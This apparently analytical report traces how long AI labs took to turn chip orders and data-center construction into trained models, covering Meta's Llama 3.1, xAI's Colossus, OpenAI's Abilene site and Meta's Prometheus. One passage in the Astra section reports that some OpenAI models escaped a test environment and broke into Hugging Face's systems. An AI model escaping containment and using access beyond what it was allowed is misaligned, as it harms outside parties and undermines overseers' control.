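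The forecast does not show how many chips Meta ordered, and Meta's total spending is a poor substitute for dating its AI expansion. The total also includes buildings and ordinary servers, which is why it fell to about $28 billion in 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release.

### From the order to Llama 3.1 405B

No public record shows which machines came from the 2022 order. By April 2024, Meta had built two clusters of 22,000 to 24,000 GPUs each for training large models, and it expected to own 350,000 GPUs by the end of the year. Many of those GPUs must have come from later orders. In October 2022, Meta had told investors that the returns on its AI spending would determine how much it invested after 2023, so ChatGPT could still influence those later orders. A year later, Meta (2023) was planning to spend on AI hardware and on data centers with a new design announced in late 2022.

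*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, less than 5% of the planned fleet of 350,000. Meta had trained the first two generations of Llama on a research supercomputer, but moved Llama 3 to its production clusters, where more chips were available. Pretraining took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 50 times as much as the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta had released a year earlier.

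At this size, each chip performed about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 41% of its peak. The run would therefore have taken:

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ (16,384 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days

Interruptions took up slightly less than 10% of the time, which brings the total to about 75 days. The real run was probably somewhat longer, because Meta used only 8,192 chips for part of it. In one 54-day period, the researchers counted 419 unexpected interruptions, an average of one every three hours. About 78% came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

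The run also kept the chips from other uses. Zuckerberg said in April that Meta was considering smaller versions of its models, but that its GPUs were "pegged training the 405B". Meta had also stopped training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 while the model was still improving, partly to start testing ideas for Llama 4.

The 405B model was still in training when the interview came out on 18 April 2024, and Meta released it on 23 July. The total delay from the October 2022 results was therefore 18 to 21 months. Counting from ChatGPT's launch gives 17 to 20 months, but Meta ordered the chips before that launch.

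| | Gemini Ultra | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | TPU v4, number not published | up to 16,384 H100s |
| Origin of the chips | in use at Google since 2020 | large order around autumn 2022, and later orders |
| Training compute | about 5 × 10^25 FLOP (estimate) | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Training ended | by December 2023 | between April and July 2024 |
| Time from ChatGPT to end of training | at most 12 months | 17 to 20 months |

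ChatGPT nevertheless changed what Meta did with its chips. Zuckerberg told Patel that after ChatGPT and the new image generators came out, Meta set up a second AI group, in addition to its research lab, to build leading models for its products. Without that group, Meta might have used more of the H100s for Reels. It would probably still have trained larger language models, since its researchers had published OPT-175B and started work on the first LLaMA before ChatGPT came out. But it might not have trained one with almost 50 times as much compute as Llama 2.

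The race may therefore have increased the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B even if it caused none of the spending on the chips. The same is true of Gemini Ultra. Competition seems to have persuaded Google to combine its projects, but it cannot have caused Google to buy the chips it had installed before the race began. A large model released after ChatGPT is weak evidence that ChatGPT caused companies to invest more. To show that, a researcher would need to know when the company ordered the chips and how many it would have bought anyway.

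### The chip shortage of 2023

Companies that did not have chips installed or on order had to join a queue. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's processors, takes months to turn a silicon wafer into finished H100 processors. It then mounts each processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a thin layer of silicon, which carries data between them much faster than an ordinary circuit board could. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS. The memory comes from other manufacturers, mainly SK Hynix for the H100. Finally, server makers install the packaged chips, usually eight to a server, and ship the servers to the buyer.

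The scarcest input limits how many chips Nvidia can deliver. With enough processors for 100,000 chips, memory for 90,000 and packaging capacity for 80,000, it can deliver 80,000. In 2023 packaging was the main constraint. That July, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that the company could make enough processors but could not package as many as its customers wanted. He planned to roughly double packaging capacity and expected the shortage to ease towards the end of 2024. In September TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the company could meet about 80% of customers' packaging needs and the shortage should ease within a year and a half. By either estimate, supply would have remained tight until about two years after ChatGPT's launch.

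Buyers waited tens of weeks for H100s, according to analysts' reports that Epoch AI cites. For purchases of tens of thousands of chips, Epoch estimates a lead time of roughly half a year. Even before the shortage, Meta took six months to add 10,000 A100s to its research supercomputer. At first, buyers couldn't avoid the wait by renting the newest chips from the largest cloud companies. Jouppi and colleagues noted in the final version of their paper, submitted in 2023, that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were not yet offering H100s in their clouds.

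Designing its own chips did not fully protect Google from supply constraints either, because TSMC also manufactures TPUs and a TPU v4 package also contains four stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Google's advantage in early 2023 was that it already had many TPUs in operation.

### Orders, deliveries and chips in use

Nvidia's data center revenue shows when the deliveries increased. The figures include networking equipment and all types of data center chips, and Nvidia's quarters end about a month later than calendar quarters.

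| Quarter ending | Data center revenue |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | $3.8 billion |
| January 2023 | $3.6 billion |
| April 2023 | $4.3 billion |
| July 2023 | $10.3 billion |
| October 2023 | $14.5 billion |
| January 2024 | $18.4 billion |

Nvidia's data-center revenue hardly changed in the first five months after ChatGPT's launch, then more than doubled in a single quarter. This is consistent with customers placing many orders in the winter of 2022–23 and waiting about half a year for delivery. But Nvidia was also delivering chips that Meta and other customers had ordered before the launch. Revenue also rose faster than the number of chips, because the H100 cost more than the A100. The later figures reflect how many chips Nvidia could obtain more than how many its customers wanted.

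A shortage changes how the effect of a race is spread over time. Suppose customers have been ordering 100,000 chips a quarter and suddenly start ordering 300,000. The supplier can increase deliveries by only 50,000 each quarter, and buyers need one quarter to install what they receive.

| Quarter | New orders | Deliveries | Unfilled orders at the end | Chips newly in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
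| 1 | 300,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 300,000 | 150,000 | 350,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 450,000 | 150,000 |
| 4 | 300,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| 5 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| 6 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 |

Orders triple at once, but the number of chips newly in use does not begin to rise until the third quarter and does not triple until the sixth. A researcher who had only the last column might conclude that demand grew gradually and started half a year later than it did. The queue also persists after deliveries catch up with new orders. A customer who orders at the end of the sixth quarter has 500,000 chips ahead of it and waits five months.

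Orders are the best of the three for dating a decision, but companies rarely publish them. Orders can also exaggerate demand, because buyers who expect a shortage may order more than they need, or order from several sellers and cancel later. Deliveries are easier to track, using Nvidia's accounts, but they run ahead of the number of chips in use, which outsiders usually have to estimate.

A buyer's place in the delivery queue could matter as much as the date of its decision. Suppose a company with free space and power ordered H100s in January 2023, needed three months to install them and trained for another three. It would have finished in January 2024 if delivery took six months, but if delivery took a year, it would have finished in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B.

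## Colossus and Grok 3: a training cluster built in four months

Google and Meta responded to ChatGPT with chips they had already bought for other purposes, but Elon Musk's company xAI had no chips when it started. Musk founded it on 9 March 2023, according to AgentWiki's *xAI and Grok*, so all of its spending came after the race start date. He launched it that July, and Fortune (2024) described it as an answer to OpenAI and ChatGPT.

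xAI also holds the best-known record for fast construction. In xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company recalls being told that its Memphis supercomputer, Colossus, would take 24 months to build. It had 100,000 H100s running there after 122 days.

### From rented chips to Memphis

xAI began by renting. It released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023. Musk said it trained Grok 2 on 24,000 H100s from the cloud company Oracle, as Mobile World Live reported, although Data Center Dynamics put the number of rented chips at around 16,000.

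In 2024 xAI and Oracle discussed a much larger cloud deal, worth $10 billion over several years. The talks failed because xAI wanted the capacity sooner than Oracle could provide it, and because Oracle doubted that xAI's preferred location had enough power. Musk said xAI would build the system itself because its "fundamental competitiveness depends on being faster than any other AI company". The end of the talks became public on 9 July 2024, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI, Oracle end talks on $10 billion server deal* (2024). By then xAI had been building in Memphis for about two months.

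xAI counts 276 days from groundbreaking in May 2024 until Colossus reached 200,000 chips in February 2025. Epoch AI dates the 200,000 chips to 17 February, which would put the groundbreaking on 17 May. It dates the first 100,000 to 2 September, and 122 days before that is 3 May. In late May, xAI announced a funding round of $6 billion. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst quoted by Fortune that June thought a server deal for 100,000 H100s might be worth $3 billion, or half of that money.

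The date of the chip order is not public. If xAI faced the usual lead time of about half a year for a purchase of this size, it ordered the chips around January or February 2024, before it broke ground or announced the funding.

| Step | Date | Time since previous step | Months since founding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding of xAI | 9 March 2023 | – | 0 |
| Public launch | July 2023 | 4 months | 4 |
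| Grok-1 released | November 2023 | 4 months | 8 |
| Chips ordered (estimate) | January or February 2024 | 2–3 months | 10–11 |
| Construction starts in Memphis | May 2024 | 3–4 months | 14 |
| 100,000 chips running | early September 2024 | 4 months | 18 |
| Grok 3's pretraining ends | early January 2025 | 4 months | 22 |
| Grok 3 released | 17 February 2025 | 6 weeks | 23 |

### How xAI saved the time

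Musk rejected estimates that building a data center would take 18 to 24 months. According to Wikipedia, he said that such a wait "means losing is a certainty". He looked for an empty building instead and found a factory in Memphis that the appliance maker Electrolux had opened in 2012 and closed in 2020. The factory gave xAI a large roofed hall, so xAI mostly had to install power, cooling, cabling and servers.

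Power was the harder problem. The factory came with a supply of 15 megawatts, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, while the city's utility estimated that Colossus would need up to 150. Instead of waiting for the grid, xAI generated its own electricity with gas turbines and engines on trucks parked beside the building. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers, considers this the most impressive part of the project. A 150-megawatt substation followed in 97 days, compared with the usual two and a half years, according to gentic.news. xAI also installed large batteries made by Tesla, Musk's car company. Batteries help because thousands of chips in a training cluster start and stop calculating at the same moment, and the resulting swings in demand strain generators.

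xAI's servers came from Dell and Supermicro, which the Bloomberg analyst expected to provide about half each. All the chips were the same Nvidia model, so technicians could repeat the same installation thousands of times. They could also start before the building was finished. Epoch AI estimates that a quarter of the chips were running by 11 August, three weeks before the rest.

Most of the evidence that the build took 122 days comes from xAI and its suppliers. Kennedy's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* describes a visit to the site, but Supermicro sponsored it. Epoch AI's dates for the largest data centers can be off by three months or more, which is nearly as long as the build itself. Still, it is hard to doubt that xAI built the cluster quickly, because Grok 3 came out nine months after construction began.

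### What the 122 days leaves out

The four-month figure starts after xAI had found a site and, probably, ordered its chips, and it ends before the main training run. Musk announced in early January 2025 that Grok 3's pretraining was complete, four months after the cluster reached 100,000 chips. Training therefore took about as long as construction, so even instant construction would have saved only half of the eight months they took together.

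xAI has not published Grok 3's training compute. If the run used 100,000 H100s at 35% of peak from 2 September until early January, or 10.6 million seconds, the result is:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 10.6 million ≈ 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP

At 30–50% of peak, the range is 3.2 to 5.3 × 10^26. The middle figure is about 18 times the estimate for GPT-4, but it would be lower if xAI spent the first weeks testing the machine. The 200,000 chips xAI mentioned when it launched Grok 3 are a poor guide to this run. xAI says adding the second 100,000 took 92 days. If that work ended in mid-February, it began in mid-November, when the run was probably more than half over.

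Grok 3's pretraining ended about 8 months after construction began, 10 to 12 months after the probable chip order and 22 months after xAI was founded. Post-training may have added a few weeks to each delay. The 22 months include time xAI spent hiring its staff and training two smaller models. Even xAI, which existed only because of the AI race and built faster than anyone else, finished its first frontier training run 25 months after ChatGPT's launch.

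### The dispute over the turbines

Memphis officials approved the project in what Fortune (2024) called "extreme haste". Environmental groups then alleged that xAI was running dozens of turbines without permits. In July 2025, about a year after the first chips started up, Shelby County granted a permit for 15 of the turbines, according to Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility*.

For its second data center, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of a former Duke Energy power plant. Mississippi regulators let it run them for up to 12 months without a permit, according to *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025). The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued under the federal Clean Air Act, which lets citizens sue polluters. The alleged emissions are more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde,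 a carcinogen, per year (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*).

The federal government took xAI's side. In October 2026 the judge refused the Trump administration's request to end the case, and the Justice Department then filed its own claim against the NAACP (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss, finding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*). Her ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether xAI broke the law.

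The dispute is therefore still unresolved, but xAI has already benefited from the time it saved. If xAI had waited for the July 2025 permit in Memphis, it could not have released Grok 3 in February 2025 unless the grid had supplied the power instead. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, is trying to buy hundreds of homes near the site, partly because neighbours have complained about noise and partly to house construction workers, according to *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel, 2026).

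### Colossus 2

xAI used the same method again. On 7 March 2025 it bought a warehouse of a million square feet in Memphis and 100 acres beside it. By 22 August, Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 cooling units on the site, enough for roughly 200 megawatts. They estimate that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI needed 15 months to get that far.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first working cluster, with about 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, to 19 October, seven and a half months after the purchase. SpaceX claims the same step took 91 days in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public. Counting back 91 days from 19 October gives 20 July, and Musk had posted a picture of the first server racks that month, so the claim probably covers installing the chips but not preparing the site.

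| Date | State of Colossus 2 | H100-equivalents | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | land clearing begins | 0 | 0 |
| 19 October 2025 | first cluster running | 278,000 | 239 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | second cluster running | 556,000 | 490 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | next expansion running | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |
| February 2027 (projected) | third building complete | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW |

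Musk announced in early 2026 that the site had reached one gigawatt. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Epoch AI's satellite images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling at the time. Epoch's estimates do not approach a gigawatt until June.

xAI matched its earlier speed by some measures but not others. The first cluster at its larger site took nearly twice as long as Colossus 1. Over the whole period, however, xAI installed about 440,000 chips in 15 months, or 29,000 a month, compared with 22,000 a month for the 200,000 chips at Colossus 1. Keeping up that pace at a site several times larger is unusual. Computing capacity grew about three times as fast as before, mostly because each new Nvidia chip is equal to about two and a half H100s. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that a later building at the site took about five months, and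 they expect the next to take four. They also note that Musk controls just over 8 gigawatts of power supply, while the planned data centers need more than 9.

### Which Grok models used Colossus 2

The new site produced models more slowly than the first one had. *Musk Unveils Colossus 2, a Gigawatt-Scale xAI Supercomputer to Train Grok 5* (Particle.news) reported that Musk planned to start training Grok 5 there in September 2025, a month before Epoch AI thinks the site's first cluster was running. xAI confirmed in January 2026 that the model was in training, and SpaceX repeated this in its share filing in May (quoted in Willison, 2026). In August, Musk was promising a release before the end of the year, according to *What Is Grok 5?* (Anna, 2026).

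Smaller releases came first. On 18 May 2026 Musk described a new version of Grok as "partially trained on Colossus 2", according to Basenor's *Grok Gets Major Upgrades*. Grok 4.5 followed on 8 July. NeuronFeed reported that xAI trained it on tens of thousands of GB300 chips. The run probably took place at Colossus 2, whose second cluster consists of GB300s. Grok 4.6, released on 12 August, came from a longer training run of the same model, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

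The first release with a confirmed link to Colossus 2 came 14 months after xAI bought the site, while Grok 3 came out nine months after groundbreaking at Colossus 1. If Grok 5 comes out in December 2026, that will be 21 months after the purchase. Construction cannot explain most of this delay, because the first cluster at Colossus 2 had more computing capacity than all of Colossus 1 had when Grok 3 came out.

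Meanwhile xAI found Colossus 1 hard to use. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that engineers had trouble linking it to the newer sites more than ten miles away, that its network was ageing, and that its chips came from several generations. The chips were mixed partly because xAI added whatever Nvidia could deliver at the time. Anthropic, one of the rivals Musk built the cluster to overtake, now pays $1.25 billion a month for a rental that also covers capacity at Colossus 2.

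### Could other companies do the same?

One could read the case as showing that the delay depends mostly on how determined a company is to shorten it. Data center developers had treated two years as normal, but xAI had 100,000 chips running in four months by reusing a building and generating its own power. It then did something similar at a larger scale, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The methods are not secret, and SemiAnalysis expects American data centers with their own power plants to exceed 40 gigawatts by 2028.

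Other facts suggest that xAI had advantages few companies share. Its investors accepted very large losses. The AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025, up from $1.6 billion the year before, according to The Decoder, while spending $12.7 billion on buildings and equipment. xAI could also get batteries from another Musk company, and it was willing to run turbines while their legal status was in doubt. A listed company that needs permits for many other data centers might not take that risk.

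The supply of turbines also limits how many companies can copy xAI at once. In 2025, xAI's orders made up 1,140 of the 1,700 megawatts on the books of Solaris, which rents xAI most of its turbines. A second customer of the same size would have had to find another supplier or wait.

The second reading fits the evidence better, at least for a race that began in 2022. xAI shortened construction and the wait for power, but it still needed money, chips and four months of training. Its timing was also lucky. It probably ordered its chips in early 2024, when Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue was five times what it had been a year earlier. A company that had an empty factory and turbines ready in January 2023 would have had to wait for H100s when the wait was longest.

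## Stargate Abilene: from a Texas building site to GPT-6 Astra

xAI saved time in Memphis by moving into an empty factory. In Abilene, Texas, OpenAI's partners started with bare land, and the record of what happened there is unusually detailed. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which draws on satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements, dates the first land clearing to 31 May 2024. OpenAI has since used the site to train GPT-5.5, released on 23 April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. The last two of the eight buildings probably did not start operating until November 2026.

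Several companies had to commit money before OpenAI could train a model in Abilene. Crusoe develops the buildings on the campus of Lancium, an energy company. Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them.

### The project before the Stargate announcement

On 18 July 2024, Crusoe (2024) announced that it was building a 200-megawatt data center in Abilene as the first phase of a larger development. Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe confirms plans for 200MW AI data center in Texas* reported that each building could hold up to 100,000 GPUs and that Crusoe expected power in 2025. The buildings began to go up in September, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. In mid-October, the law firm Paul Hastings (2024) announced that it had advised Crusoe on a $3.4 billion joint venture with two investors to pay for the first two buildings.

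The date of Oracle's lease is not public. *Crusoe Begins Second Phase of Abilene Data Center, Adding Six Buildings* (Raffetto, 2025) reports that Oracle originally planned to rent the site and sublet it to Microsoft for OpenAI's use. Paul Hastings describes the buildings as "build-to-suit", meaning that Crusoe designed them for a particular tenant. Investors are unlikely to have put $3.4 billion into such buildings without a tenant, so Oracle had probably committed by October 2024, and perhaps before the land clearing in May. The start of construction is therefore the best available proxy for the decision, and mid-October is a late estimate.

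In January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI data centers. Abilene became its flagship site, although construction there was already almost eight months old. Counting from the announcement would therefore make the project look about eight months faster than it was. More than half a year after the announcement, heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reported that the Stargate joint venture had apparently signed no contracts for new buildings, while Oracle and OpenAI were building in Abilene without SoftBank.

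Using the same starting date for the other Stargate sites causes the opposite error. Construction at the six other American sites began between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), so it started roughly six months to a year after the announcement. Totals for planned capacity can also mislead. In late April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) said the company had already passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. A week earlier, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) had put Abilene, the only Stargate site then operating, at about 0.3 gigawatts.

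### Why construction began 18 months after ChatGPT

Crews started clearing the Abilene site 18 months after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI has not explained the delay, but it probably had several causes.

OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that he had expected GPT-4 to take off, and that OpenAI had been paying about 200 people to test ChatGPT before the launch. So in November 2022 the company had no reason to have ordered a building of this size for ChatGPT's users.

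OpenAI also lacked the money. Altman told reporters in Abilene in September 2025 that chips make up a very large part of the cost, and that OpenAI has trouble paying for them in advance because its revenue arrives over the many months in which customers use them (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. 'Stargate' datacenters*). Paying in advance must have been even harder in early 2023, when ChatGPT had barely begun to earn anything. In Abilene, OpenAI avoided most of the initial cost because investors paid for the buildings and Oracle paid for the chips, but it had to persuade other companies that the demand would last. Sacra reports $9.6 billion of debt from JPMorgan, $5 billion of equity and a 15-year lease.

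Even with the money, OpenAI would have needed chips and a site. H100s were scarce throughout 2023, and the newer GB200s did not reach Abilene until June 2025. Finding land with enough power also takes time. When OpenAI looked for more sites in January 2025, it received over 300 proposals from 30 states and did not announce the five winners until September. Abilene had a 200-megawatt substation built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, which Epoch AI considers sufficient for the first two buildings. That power supply was evidently planned before ChatGPT existed. If the site had needed a new grid connection, OpenAI might still be waiting.

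It is uncertain how much of the project is due to the AI race. Altman told the reporters that "we cannot fall behind" in building infrastructure, but he also said that all the planned sites together would not meet the demand for ChatGPT. With a product this popular, OpenAI would have needed more chips even without a rival. Abilene is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT's success led to new construction, but weaker evidence that competition did.

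### Building by building

Oracle began delivering racks of GB200 chips in June 2025, when the first building was nearly finished. Epoch AI estimates that the building was fully operational by 26 September, 16 months after land clearing began. Cleanview counts 12 months from the start of vertical construction and has not measured a faster project.

| Date | Buildings operating | H100-equivalents | Power for computing | Share of final capacity | Months since land clearing |
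|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 127,000 | 103 MW | 12.5% | 16 |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 255,000 | 206 MW | 25% | 19 |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 509,000 | 412 MW | 50% | 24 |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 764,000 | 618 MW | 75% | 27 |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 100% | 29 |

The power figures exclude cooling and other equipment, which bring the site's total to about 1.2 gigawatts. Each building holds around 50,000 chips, half the maximum in the 2024 plan.

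Crusoe began the six later buildings only in March 2025, so their construction times are much shorter than the last column suggests. These buildings needed separate financing, which the law firm Husch Blackwell describes as the second phase of a $15 billion joint venture. They also needed more power than the old substation could supply. Crusoe added gas turbines on the site, and a second substation of one gigawatt looked complete by July 2026.

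Some of these dates are uncertain by months. Epoch AI's analysts judge whether a building is in use from cooling equipment, construction vehicles and the number of parked cars. In mid-April 2026 they counted four buildings as operational, including buildings 3 and 4, which had looked finished from above since March. Oracle then wrote that 200 megawatts were running, which is only enough for two buildings, so the analysts moved their estimated date for buildings 3 and 4 to late May.

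Oracle promised the finished campus would be the world's largest "supercluster". By Epoch AI's count, Abilene has never been the largest AI data center. It passed a million H100-equivalents in November 2026, months after xAI's Colossus 2 did.

### GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 23 April 2026, and six days later the company confirmed that it had trained the model in Abilene on GB200 systems. But "trained" may refer only to post-training. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* states that OpenAI used the GB200 cluster only for reinforcement learning, and never at the scale of 100,000 chips that OpenAI and Nvidia had suggested. According to Signal Hub's *Semiconductors & Advanced Manufacturing* (2026), which summarises the analysis, OpenAI pretrained the model on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. If so, the pretraining must have happened elsewhere,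 perhaps at one of the Microsoft sites that OpenAI also uses, because Epoch AI lists only newer chips in Abilene.

This account is plausible because Abilene had only about 50,000 chips until late December 2025, which left little time for a very large pretraining run before an April release. Brockman also described Astra, the later model, as "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". If SemiAnalysis is right, GPT-5.5 shows how soon a new site can contribute to a model, but not how soon it can train one from scratch.

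The chips may not have been fully usable at first, either. Cleanview cites a report by The Information that problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter. Brockman agreed when Stratechery's interviewer suggested that a difficult start with Nvidia's hardware had made it harder to release very large models on time.

OpenAI has not said when GPT-5.5's training ended. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, lists web pages collected until December 2025 and other data from as late as February 2026. On 12 March, Altman said OpenAI was training a model "right now on the first site in Abilene" and that he hoped it would be the world's best. *GPT-6*, a web page that collects such statements, interprets this as a reference to GPT-6. GPT-5.5 seems more likely, because it came out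 six weeks later and OpenAI was still collecting web pages for Astra in May. If so, GPT-5.5's training ended between mid-March and its release on 23 April.

### GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the better test of the full delay. OpenAI said the model came from its largest training run, which used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Texas site, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang gave about the same number and mentioned plans for 400,000, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). At 50,000 chips per building, 100,000 chips fill two buildings and 400,000 would fill all eight, so the run used roughly a quarter of the site's final capacity. If OpenAI used noticeably more than 100,000 chips in Abilene, some must have been in Buildings 3 and 4, which were not available until about late May.

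OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the web data runs to May 2026 and the newest data of any kind to 6 August. Training therefore ended between 6 August and the release on 3 September. The summary also says Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model, which suggests a new pretraining run. Brockman would not confirm this when Stratechery asked him, so OpenAI may have done part of the pretraining at another site, as it apparently did for GPT-5.5.

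A safety problem delayed the end of the run. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to improve its security, as *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the pause covered some of Astra's training. The company held back a larger run, for future versions of Astra, until 28 August. Those two weeks count towards Astra's total delay even though the chips were ready.

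OpenAI has not published the length of the run or its training compute. If 100,000 of these chips, or 255,000 H100-equivalents, ran for 90 days at 35% of their peak, they performed:

255,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 7 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about three times the middle estimate for GPT-4.5 and twice the estimate for Grok 3. Ninety days is roughly the time from the end of the web crawl in May to the latest data in August, but the run may have started before the crawl ended. The result would be lower if OpenAI spent much of that time on reinforcement learning.

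### How long the site took to produce a model

The table gives the delays in months. Its dates for the end of training are mid-March to 23 April 2026 for GPT-5.5 and 6 August to 3 September 2026 for Astra.

| Counting from | End of GPT-5.5's training | Release of GPT-5.5 | End of Astra's training | Release of Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch, 30 November 2022 | 39–41 | 41 | 44–45 | 45 |
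| Land clearing, 31 May 2024 | 21–23 | 23 | 26–27 | 27 |
| Late estimate for the lease, 16 October 2024 | 17–18 | 18 | 22–23 | 23 |
| Stargate announcement, January 2025 | 14–15 | 15 | 18–19 | 19 |

Astra's total delay was 26 to 27 months from the start of construction, or 22 to 23 if the decision came as late as October 2024. Adding the 18 months before construction gives almost four years from ChatGPT to the end of the run. Faster construction could have shortened only part of that time. Once Abilene had 100,000 working chips, OpenAI needed another seven to eight months to finish Astra, while xAI finished Grok 3's pretraining four months after its first 100,000 chips were running. But Astra's figure includes post-training and the safety pause, and OpenAI was also training GPT-5.5 in Abilene during that time.

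OpenAI saved time by starting before the site was complete. If it had waited for all eight buildings and then trained for 90 days, the run would have had four times as much computing capacity but would have ended around the end of January 2027, 32 months after the land clearing. The largest run that Abilene makes possible could not have finished by December 2026. A single construction project can therefore affect the data more than once, first through a model trained in the early buildings and later through a larger one that uses the whole site.

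The wait between training and release seems to have become very short. It was seven months for GPT-4, but at most six weeks for GPT-5.5 and four for Astra, even though OpenAI delayed Astra's release for extra safety tests. Competition may be part of the reason, as GPT-5.5 appeared one week after a new model from Anthropic, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). But the comparison exaggerates the change, because GPT-4's seven months included much of its post-training.

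### The expansion that went to Microsoft

In September 2025, when the campus was half built, OpenAI and Oracle announced a 600-megawatt expansion on a neighbouring site. OpenAI cancelled the plan in March 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI decided to put the capacity elsewhere, and that Microsoft has since agreed with Crusoe to take over that site. Epoch lists the site at 900 megawatts, which is probably the same 600-megawatt expansion with cooling and other equipment included.

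The cancellation did not affect the eight original buildings, so it delayed neither GPT-5.5 nor Astra. But an announced expansion is poor evidence for a company's future training runs. OpenAI's share of this one fell to zero within six months, while construction continued for Microsoft. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's first 740,000 H100-equivalents there in September 2027 and about twice as many by November. The change of customer would have had little effect on a forecast of the industry's total capacity, but anyone who used the announcement to forecast OpenAI's next model could have been wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips.

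## Meta's Prometheus and Hyperion: two building speeds and the wait for power

Abilene's first two buildings could use an existing substation, but Meta's two largest AI projects have finished buildings that cannot run any chips because the power plants meant to supply them are not ready.

Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, is a cluster of conventional data centers, rented buildings and large tents. By the end of August 2026 it had about 536,000 H100-equivalents in operation. Hyperion, a campus in rural northeastern Louisiana, has none in operation yet, although crews began clearing the land in December 2024 and had completed three buildings by September 2026.

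### When the projects began

Mark Zuckerberg announced the two clusters in July 2025, when both projects were already well under way. He said Prometheus would come online in 2026 and Hyperion would be able to grow to 5 gigawatts over several years, as ITPro reported.

Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* dates the land clearing for the first two buildings in Ohio to April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT and about half a year before Meta's large chip order for Reels. The AI race cannot have caused that decision, though it may have caused the later ones. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) reports that Meta leased more data center capacity in advance in the second half of 2024 than any of its large competitors, mostly in Ohio. In June 2025, Meta began clearing land for a new group of tents. Prometheus has at least three starting dates, so the total delay depends on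 which part of the cluster a model used.

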